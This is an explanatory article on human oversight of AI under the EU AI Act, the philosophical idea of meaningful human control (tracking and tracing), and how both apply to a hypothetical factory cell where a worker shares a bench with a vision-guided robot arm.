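# Human oversight requirements for AI and what they mean for robots that work alongside people

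## What are human oversight and collaborative robots?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. For example, a senior radiologist might audit the diagnoses that colleagues reach with an AI tool, or a warehouse supervisor might watch a fleet of robots on a screen, with the power to halt them. "Collaborative robot", or "cobot", is the everyday name for an industrial robot, usually an arm, that works near people without a fence around it. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots at their workplace, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work. Some cobots follow fixed programs, while others now use machine learning and computer vision to recognise parts and adapt to the person beside them. Rules for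 AI and rules for machines can both apply to this second group.

A robot arm is harder to oversee than software that only makes recommendations. A clerk can check a doubtful recommendation before acting on it, but a robot arm can finish a dangerous movement before the person next to it has begun to react.

### Why lawmakers ask for people to watch over AI

AI systems fail in ways that testing before sale does not always reveal. Their accuracy can decline as conditions move away from those in the training data, they can meet situations that nobody foresaw, and attackers can feed them misleading inputs. A system can also work as designed and still treat people unfairly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from risks of this kind and describes the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act as a way to deal with those that remain after technical safeguards are in place.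 The duty covers high-risk AI systems, which are those in the categories that carry the Act's strictest product requirements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had already recognised human oversight in its 2019 AI Principles as a guard against misuse and against uses outside a system's purpose, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

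Gaube and colleagues propose a working definition of human oversight in which a person is assigned and trained to monitor a system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard, and to intervene when it falls short. The person must have the understanding to recognize a problem and the control to act on it, so merely being present is not enough. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

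### "Collaborative" describes the application

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for robot cells. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction that the standard does not use the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. ISO (2025) makes the same point in ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot makers. The American standard R15.06 has also dropped the term, according to the trade news site Manufacturing Dive.

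A robot application includes the arm, the gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment, and the danger depends on all of them. In ISO's examples, an arm that handles hot metal bolts poses a different hazard from one that handles boxes of paper tissues. A manufacturer can fit an arm with force sensors and rounded edges but cannot know what a customer will put in its gripper.

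An application is collaborative if, for at least part of the robot's task, a person and the robot are in the same safeguarded space, meaning the space where protective measures are active. That test is about location. A second classification, which EU-OSHA takes from the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues, is about the work itself:

- In coexistence, people and robots share a space but no task, as when a worker passes a delivery robot in a corridor.
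- In cooperation they share a goal but their tasks stay independent: a robot sets out parts and a worker assembles them.
- In collaboration they also divide the subtasks between them in time and space, for example by lifting and positioning a heavy object together.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, adds a level called responsive collaboration, in which the robot adjusts its path in real time to the person's movements.

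The two schemes do not match, because a worker and a robot that merely coexist can still make up a collaborative application if they share the safeguarded space. Such cases are not rare, since the Federation finds that in most current applications people and robots work side by side on independent or sequential tasks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 2027. It makes a coarser distinction, between coexistence in a shared space and human-machine interaction, and manufacturers must adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to whichever of the two is present.

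### The example cell

In a hypothetical factory cell, a worker and a robot arm assemble gearboxes at the same bench. The arm takes gears, shafts and bearings from trays and places them in a metal housing. The worker fits the seals, tightens the bolts and checks the result. A vision system with cameras above the bench, trained on example images, selects the next part for the arm to pick up. It also predicts where the worker's hands will move so that the arm can plan a path around them. A separate safety function, meaning one intended to prevent or reduce injury, measures how close the worker is and slows the arm when the worker comes near. It does not use the vision system's predictions. Scheduling software sets the pace by deciding when the next housing arrives.

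This example cell is a collaborative application by ISO's test, because the worker and the arm share a safeguarded space. By Onnasch's scheme it is mostly cooperation, and it becomes collaboration when the arm holds a housing steady while the worker bolts it. The scheduling software deserves as much attention as the arm. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take ergonomic principles into account, including "avoiding a machine-determined work rate", and EU-OSHA's survey data associate cobots with more intense work and less autonomy. This association doesn't show that the robots are the cause, since factories that buy cobots may already run at a faster pace.

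The firm that makes a robot arm is the arm's manufacturer. An arm alone cannot assemble anything, so ISO treats a robot on its own as partly completed machinery. Another firm, the integrator, joins the arm to its gripper, cameras, sensors and control program and delivers a working cell. If the integrator sells that cell under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the finished machine under the Machinery Regulation. The same applies to a factory that builds the cell for itself, because under European Union law anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use is also a manufacturer.

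The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example cell, a software company sells the vision system under its own brand and is the provider, while the gearbox factory is the deployer. If the integrator had commissioned the vision system and sold it as its own, the integrator would be the provider instead. The scheduling software comes from another vendor, which is a provider only if the software counts as an AI system, meaning roughly that it infers from its input how to produce a schedule. These terms remain useful even though, according to EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, EU legislators removed machinery from the direct reach of the Act's technical duties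 for high-risk systems in July 2026, before those duties had begun to apply.

### The operator, the person at risk and the overseer

"Operator" has several meanings. On the factory floor, it means the worker who runs the machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, it covers anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. ISO (2025), in a draft vocabulary for robotics, uses it more narrowly, for the person designated to change parameters and programs and to start, monitor and stop the robot. In the AI Act, an operator is a provider, deployer, importer or other body in the supply chain, so the factory meaning does not apply there.

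In machinery law, an exposed person is anyone who is wholly or partly in a danger zone. Having just a hand in the zone is enough, so a visitor who leans over the bench is exposed without being an operator.

The overseer is the person assigned to monitor the AI system and intervene. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers from the people who do the task. In their hospital example, front-line radiologists read scans with an AI tool, while a senior radiologist and a safety officer oversee the arrangement. The example cell has only one worker at the bench, who is both the operator and an exposed person, reaching into the danger zone many times an hour. If the factory also assigns that worker to watch the vision system's choices and stop the arm when something looks wrong, the worker is the overseer too. A shift supervisor could also oversee the cell from a distance, without risk of injury.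 According to *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act, whoever oversees the system needs competence, training and authority. A worker who must ask permission before halting the line doesn't have enough authority.

### In the loop, on the loop

Writers on AI often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test based on what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if no output could take effect. The person is on the loop if the system would produce its output anyway, but the person could prevent, change or override it.

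Baum and Laux see the human's role change in kind between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation, though the scale presents the change as just another step. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the person is distracted, the computer therefore does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

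Someone whose signature is required is in the loop, even if they click "approve" on every case without judgment. They are a necessary part of the process, but they may not be paying attention or overseeing anything. Baum and Laux therefore describe human oversight as being on the loop. By this they mean that the overseer is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and is in a position to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They propose this as clearer vocabulary, not as an interpretation of the AI Act's own terms.

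Corrections also differ in their timing. Synchronous correction happens before an individual output takes effect, however long the delay, so reviewing a batch of decisions held overnight still qualifies. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews logs daily or weekly and changes how the system will behave in future, too late to change the decisions already logged. Anticipatory correction means setting limits before the system acts and revising them in light of what it does. The revision is essential because Baum and Laux class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design.

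Their example is an autonomous car. If the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it picks its own route around traffic and the driver can overrule it, the driver is a switch for routing. The same car brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any human to correct it in real time, so no one in the car oversees that braking synchronously. A person who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity, or the distance at which they trigger, still has anticipatory control over them.

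Like the braking car, the arm in the example cell slows without anyone's approval when the worker's hand comes near, and nobody could veto the slowing in time. An engineer corrects it in advance by setting the distance at which the slowing begins and resetting that distance after studying near misses. The worker will often have no such power, because the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to prevent operators from changing settings where the change could create a hazard. The person most exposed to the fastest danger in the cell is therefore unlikely to be the one who can correct the system. Under Baum and Laux's definition, the engineer counts as an overseer only if they keep monitoring the cell and can still step in, so someone who set the distance once and never came back does not count.

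The worker can have more control over the choice of parts. The worker acts as a gate if the arm waits for a button press before fitting each gear. If the arm fits gears by default but the worker can reject them, the worker acts as a switch, provided the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to see a wrong gear before it is in the housing. The worker may have no way to correct the schedule, but a production engineer who reviews cycle times every Friday can correct it asynchronously.

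Baum and Laux add a second dimension, which is how the person arrives at a judgment. In what they call a complementary arrangement, the person could reach the same judgment by independent means. In a hybrid one, the judgment depends on the machine's own representations, as when a surgeon sees the boundaries of tissue through an augmented-reality overlay. The difference is one of degree. A worker who checks each gear against the drawing judges it independently of the system being overseen. A worker who has come to look only at whatever the vision system highlights on a screen can press the same stop button but no longer provides an independent check.

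A similar loss can occur whenever one person both does the work and oversees it. Baum and Laux see no logical obstacle to combining the roles, but a person who takes part in a process can lose critical distance from it. One danger they name is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In the example cell, a worker with this bias might bolt down a wrong gear because the vision system chose it, or stop watching the arm because it has always slowed in time.

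Baum and Laux suggest two remedies for the double role. One is to add an independent overseer at a slower level, such as a quality engineer who audits finished gearboxes. The other is to design the system to reveal disagreements, for instance by alerting the worker when a torque test contradicts the vision system's choice of gear. They do not expect either remedy to remove the tension. Both are also better at catching wrong gears than preventing injuries, since an audit would come after any collision.

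## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Meaningful human control is an attempt to say what it would take for people to be in control of a machine. The system should respond to human reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to a responsible person. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase into use, and philosophers later gave it a more exact meaning. In the example cell, a quality engineer who finds a wrong gear after assembly and a worker with a stop button both have some influence, but neither can prevent a fast collision.

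### A phrase from the weapons debate

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less definite in 2011, when it wrote that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system applied the laws of war properly.

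*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, pointed out that somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

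In November 2026, the states in the UN's weapons talks gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The EU AI Act uses the term "human oversight", not "meaningful human control". Oversight is a job a person does, whereas meaningful human control is a property of a whole arrangement of people and machines, including the people who designed it. A factory could appoint a capable overseer for the example cell and still run scheduling software that takes no account of anyone's safety. The two terms are easy to confuse because many writers also call oversight "meaningful". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms,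 and the four conditions it proposes apply to the overseer. "Meaningful human involvement", a phrase from data protection law, is a third idea.

### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 many governments and scholars had endorsed the principle, but engineers had no theory to design from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their everyday actions, which is known as guidance control. On this account, the mental process behind an action must be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them, and it must be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to help an injured person in the street but be unable to leave the house, so the first condition isn't met. Someone who has been brainwashed may meet the first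 condition but not the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They use Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. Its behaviour has to vary with those reasons, but it doesn't have to understand them. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect whether children are present at a target. The system tracks their presence if it would report children who were there and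 would not report any if there were none. It must also track what the commander has reason to do, so if the children's presence is a reason to call off the attack, the system has to change its behaviour accordingly.

Good results alone don't show that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers then found that it relied on the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

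Under the *tracing* condition, there must be at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements at once:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them because of the role they occupy.

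The everyday example of tracing is the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. With machines, the earlier choice may be another person's. An airline pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so the pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. In checking, the pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did everything properly but one of these people did not, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

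If nobody meets both requirements, there may be a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A victim might still receive compensation, since some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so courts may find it hard to convict someone who never had that kind of control.

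### Control without a hand on the controls

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine from moment to moment. In the weapons debate, scholars disagreed about whether control requires this. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when deciding where and how to deploy a weapon.

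Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle that people can have moral control over a system from a distance and in advance, provided that the system keeps responding to the right reasons and somebody understands what they have set in motion. But they doubt that following a procedure is enough in practice. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, how well its software resists tampering, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place and how well its crew is trained, and official rules can't guarantee that the commander is able to do so. The commander must also feel that the machine's actions are their own, but people who depend on computers for decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results.

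By the same reasoning, a person in the loop may lack control, because someone who presses a button by reflex has neither the information nor the options to respond to a reason.

Designers can also improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings rather than the machine. An automated car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Similarly, a factory can move the sharpest parts to a fenced station so that the arm at the shared bench never handles them near a person.

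### Turning the conditions into design properties

"Respond to the relevant moral reasons" is not an instruction that an engineer can follow directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four more practical properties from tracking and tracing:

- *An explicit moral domain.* Carmakers already define the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated car may drive itself. The moral version adds what the system ought to do to what it can do. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.
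- *Compatible representations.* The person and the machine need matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. If the driver believes that the car is in control and the car's software has the driver down as in control, nobody is.
- *Ability and authority to match responsibility.* A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Ability includes time, so a car that alerts its driver at the last second has reduced the driver's ability to act.
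- *Links between the machine's actions and human decisions.* People who make a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, an investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to it, which means that somebody has to log them.

The group, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, came up with these properties by brainstorming and illustrated them with two scenarios, an automated car and a hiring tool. The properties are therefore design proposals, and there is no evidence yet that systems built this way cause less harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of the four properties necessary but don't claim that together they are sufficient.

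If responsibility has to match ability, the factory in the example can't fairly make the worker at the bench responsible for preventing a collision that is over before they can react. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as scapegoats in this way.

### Whose reasons count at the bench?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' list of civilian fields in which others had discussed meaningful human control covers automated vehicles, truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and content moderation, but not factory robots. Sterz and colleagues mention a robot that helps a person with assembly, but as an example of oversight, where the overseer might need a stop button or manual control. Applying tracking and tracing to a robot that shares a workbench with a person therefore requires some extrapolation from cars and weapons.

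Tracking is easiest to judge for the safety function that slows the arm. The relevant reason is that the arm should not injure the worker, and the function passes the counterfactual test if it would slow the arm whenever the worker came close and not otherwise. But the function measures only distance, so it treats a smooth housing and a sharp-edged shaft alike, although the worker has more reason to keep clear of the shaft. An engineer can allow for this by setting the distance for the most dangerous part. The cell then responds to the reason because of the engineer's foresight rather than anything the arm detects.

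The vision system could fail the same way the wolf classifier did. If every training image showed workers in blue gloves, it might have learned to follow blue objects instead of hands, and nobody would find out until someone worked bare-handed. The safety function would still slow the arm, but the arm's planned path could lead straight towards the worker's hand.

The difficulty with the scheduling software is that people disagree. Suppose the worker's wrist hurts and they want to slow down, while the employer wants the usual output. If the next housing still arrives on time, the software is responding to the employer's reason and not the worker's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, moral and relevant. A system can meet this requirement without always tracking its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of others in the chain, such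 as designers or legislators. An employer could therefore try to argue that a cell that doesn't respond to its worker's reasons is under meaningful human control.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because avoiding injury is clearly a moral reason and meeting a production target may not be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to obey the traffic rules society has set through public authority, not each driver's own interpretation of them. Machinery law can play a similar part in a factory. Its principle of avoiding a machine-determined work rate makes the worker's wish to slow down more than a personal preference. The principle does not settle how far the worker may slow the line, or for how long.

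For conflicts of this kind, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that designers identify the people affected, collect their reasons through interviews and workshops, and write the outcome into the system's moral domain. For example, the factory might agree with its workers that anyone at the bench may hold back the next housing. This procedure reveals the conflict before the cell starts running, but it gives the worker no extra bargaining power, and the employer may refuse.

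Even then the cell could be under meaningful human control, because such control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is to blame. An employer who keeps the pace despite knowing that it injures people would be in much the same position.

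### Who understands the whole cell?

Tracing is difficult because knowledge of the robot cell is spread across several parties. The arm's manufacturer knows its forces and stopping behaviour but not what the gripper will hold. The integrator knows the layout and the safety function but may never see a night shift. The vision system's provider knows the training images. The employer knows the workers and the pace, but perhaps little about the rest.

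Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case with the same structure. The programmers know a weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody intends misuse, and together they know every relevant fact, but there is still a responsibility gap because no single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

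In the example cell, the vision provider might know that the system often loses track of hands in dark gloves, and assume that the integrator has dealt with it. The factory's safety manager might fully accept responsibility for the workers while believing that the cameras protect their hands. To meet the condition, the provider would have to tell the safety manager about the problem, or the integrator would have to appoint an engineer who learns the limits of every component and is responsible for how they work together. The condition requires only that this person be able to understand the system, so good documentation and training count towards it, but a contract that names a responsible person without informing them does not.

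Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the general difficulty the "problem of many hands". They add a "problem of many things", because sensors, processors and motors also influence one another. As a remedy, they propose logging decisions, which would show who set the slowing distance and who approved the training images. But logs help mainly after an accident, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to do more than assign blame. They want someone in the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the accident.

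### Is the idea precise enough to use?

The oldest complaint about "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is vague. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase was spreading without that detail. Some people meant control over a weapon system, others over its critical functions or over each attack. UNIDIR advised people to state what is being controlled every time they use the phrase. The same advice helps in a factory, where "the cell is under human control" could mean that a worker chooses the gear, an engineer sets the distance at which the arm slows, or a production manager sets the pace.

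Tracking and tracing are a response to the criticism that "meaningful human control" is vague, and others have tried to make them more specific. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on turning tracking into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving. The work is unfinished, and Veluwenkamp found an ambiguity in the theory that needed to be resolved before designers could take it further.

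A more serious weakness for anyone who has to approve a machine is the lack of a measurable threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must decide how reliably a system has to respond, and that the answer varies with the setting. A care robot, for instance, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say they can't state how much control is enough in a given context, and call for research in practice to find out. They argue that control comes in degrees and that improving any of the four properties increases it. This makes the idea useful for comparing two designs of the same cell, but an inspector can't pass or fail a cell using these concepts alone.

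Shared tasks raise a different problem. Tracking assumes that people have reasons the machine can respond to, but in close cooperation the machine helps shape those reasons. Baum and Laux note that a person's dependence on the machine can become mutual if the system adapts to its user. In the example cell, the worker learns where the arm usually goes and begins to reach around it. If the vision system keeps learning, it adjusts the arm's path to the new reach, and the worker adapts again. After a month the two may work together smoothly without anyone having decided that this was a good way to assemble gearboxes.

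Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer partial answers. One is shared control, in which the person and the machine work on the task together and neither holds all the authority, as in some robot-assisted surgery. They also suggest that a machine could test whether a person has noticed its intention before it commits to an action. For example, an arm might begin a movement slowly and continue only once the worker's hand had moved away. Both measures help with coordination, but neither can establish what the worker wants. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that a machine can infer people's preferences just by observing their behaviour, since people don't plan as rationally as such methods assume. At the bench, the schedule also affects behaviour. To a system that learns from movements, a worker who reaches past the arm to keep up with the next housing looks like someone who prefers to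 work fast and close to the arm.

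## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and other articles require the deployer to appoint those people and equip them for the work. Both duties are necessary because overriding a system takes a built-in way to do it and a capable person assigned to use it.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* has five paragraphs. The European Parliament and Council's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left all five as they were but changed when they apply and to which products.

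### From ethics guidelines to law

The Commission's first AI strategy, in 2018, did not mention human oversight, though the Commission already wanted people to be able to retrace the steps behind a system's decisions. According to Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, the first detailed account of oversight appeared in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so intensive testing could make up for weaker oversight.

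The group also distinguished three approaches to oversight, which AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in a guide to Article 14. In human participation, people can intervene in every decision the system makes, which AESIA considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. In human control, they can intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor its operation. In human command, they can oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide whether and when to use it. AESIA adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more verification and governance a system needs. By that principle, a machine that is too fast for anyone to correct needs the most testing.

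The Commission took up the guidelines in its 2020 White Paper and gave examples of oversight measures. A person might validate each output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or watch the system in operation and disable it if necessary. Designers might also set a limit at which the system hands the decision to a person. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A joint EU declaration on digital rights in 2023 repeated the call for human oversight, but only as a political commitment.

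### Design first, oversight for what remains

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that natural persons (human beings) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Monitoring software may therefore help the human overseer but can't replace them, and a thorough review before launch isn't enough.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the instructions tell an overseer to read every case, but a long queue leads them to approve cases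 unread, that is arguably foreseeable, and the provider should design for it.

Paragraph 2 gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *Article 9*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's risk management provision, sets out the order in which the provider must deal with risks. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For those it can't eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

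A provider that could remove a hazard by redesigning the system therefore shouldn't leave it for an overseer to catch. But Article 9(5) doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable, and in practice the provider makes that judgment first. The paper *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* concludes that further guidance is needed.

### Measures built in and measures left to the deployer

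Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider identifies the measures, builds some into the system before sale when technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to carry out.

The scheduling software in the example cell illustrates the split. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI tools for managing workers as an example of high-risk use. If the software learned each worker's pace and assigned work accordingly, it would probably count as high-risk. Its provider could build in a screen that shows why the next housing is arriving sooner, with a control for delaying it. The provider could also specify that a supervisor should review the week's schedules with the workers, which only the factory can arrange.

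The provider may use "either one or both" kinds of measure. The rest of the law makes it hard to take this literally, as permission to build in nothing and leave everything to office procedures. Paragraph 4 relies on functions such as an override, which a customer can rarely add to finished software, and Article 9 puts design before everything else.

Griesel and Matschak, who wrote before the Act's adoption, think proportionality leaves less room for minimal oversight than it might seem to. Lawmakers have already classed these systems as high-risk, so even the milder measures have to be fairly demanding.

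A company also can't avoid the requirement by putting a person in the loop and arguing that the person makes the system safe. This point appears in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. Human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or area of use, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk. The provider and deployer are responsible for oversight because the system is high-risk.

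### Five abilities for the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
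- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

AESIA's guide gives the example of a smart insulin pump with a physical fault that distorts the patient's blood readings. The AI system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. To prevent this, a doctor would have to know that the proposal depends on a sensor that can fail, recognise that the dose doesn't suit the patient, and be able to reject it. Stopping the system also has to leave it in a *safe* state. Stopping the pump prevents an overdose but could leave a patient without insulin, so the provider has to work out what should happen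 after someone presses the stop button.

Under AESIA's strict reading of Article 14, the design should let people interpret the system's reasoning mechanisms as well as its results. That would be hard to achieve with a large neural network. The wording of Article 14 supports a narrower requirement, since it covers the system's capacities, limitations and output but not its inner workings. Article 13, on information for deployers, also supports the narrower reading, because it requires the provider to describe the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable".

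None of the five abilities requires a person to approve each output in advance, so the overseer can monitor the system and intervene when needed ("human on the loop").

### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter, human-in-the-loop rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

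The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. This exception covers settings where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of asylum.

Police who are exempt from the double check still face other limits when they search recorded material for a suspect. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, they need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest, except when they use the system to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use and delete the personal data linked to it. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the system's output.

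### What the deployer has to do

An overseer can only understand a system if the provider has disclosed enough about it. *Article 13* requires instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, including the technical ones that help people interpret outputs. The instructions must also state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For example, if a system often loses track of hands in dark gloves, the overseer should be able to learn that from the instructions.

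Knowledge about a system can also be lost when one company turns another's product into a high-risk system and becomes its new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must then hand over, including technical documentation and the system's known limitations and failure modes. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

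Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define support. It could reasonably include enough time for the task, a technician to call, and a manager who backs the overseer's decision to stop the system. The deployer can decide how to organise its staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

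The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A recurring fault that an overseer notices can therefore lead to a report and a suspension as well as an override, provided that someone in the company passes the observation on. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

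### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. It has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The European Commission explained in answers to common questions that the article, in its original form, required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

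The Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to promote AI literacy. Parliament and the Council instead kept a duty on companies but made it less strict. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", suited to people's knowledge and the context of use, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission and the member states must support companies in this, and the Commission must also publish practical examples. Parliament and the Council said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most.

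Under the new wording, a company that gives its staff sensible training probably complies even if some of them learn little. Article 26 is more demanding because anyone overseeing a high-risk system must actually have the necessary competence. The amendment did not lower that standard, but it postponed the date from which deployers must meet it.

### When the rules apply

From 2 December 2027, Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machinery is no longer among the products to which these articles apply directly. Parliament and the Council postponed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities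 were not ready.

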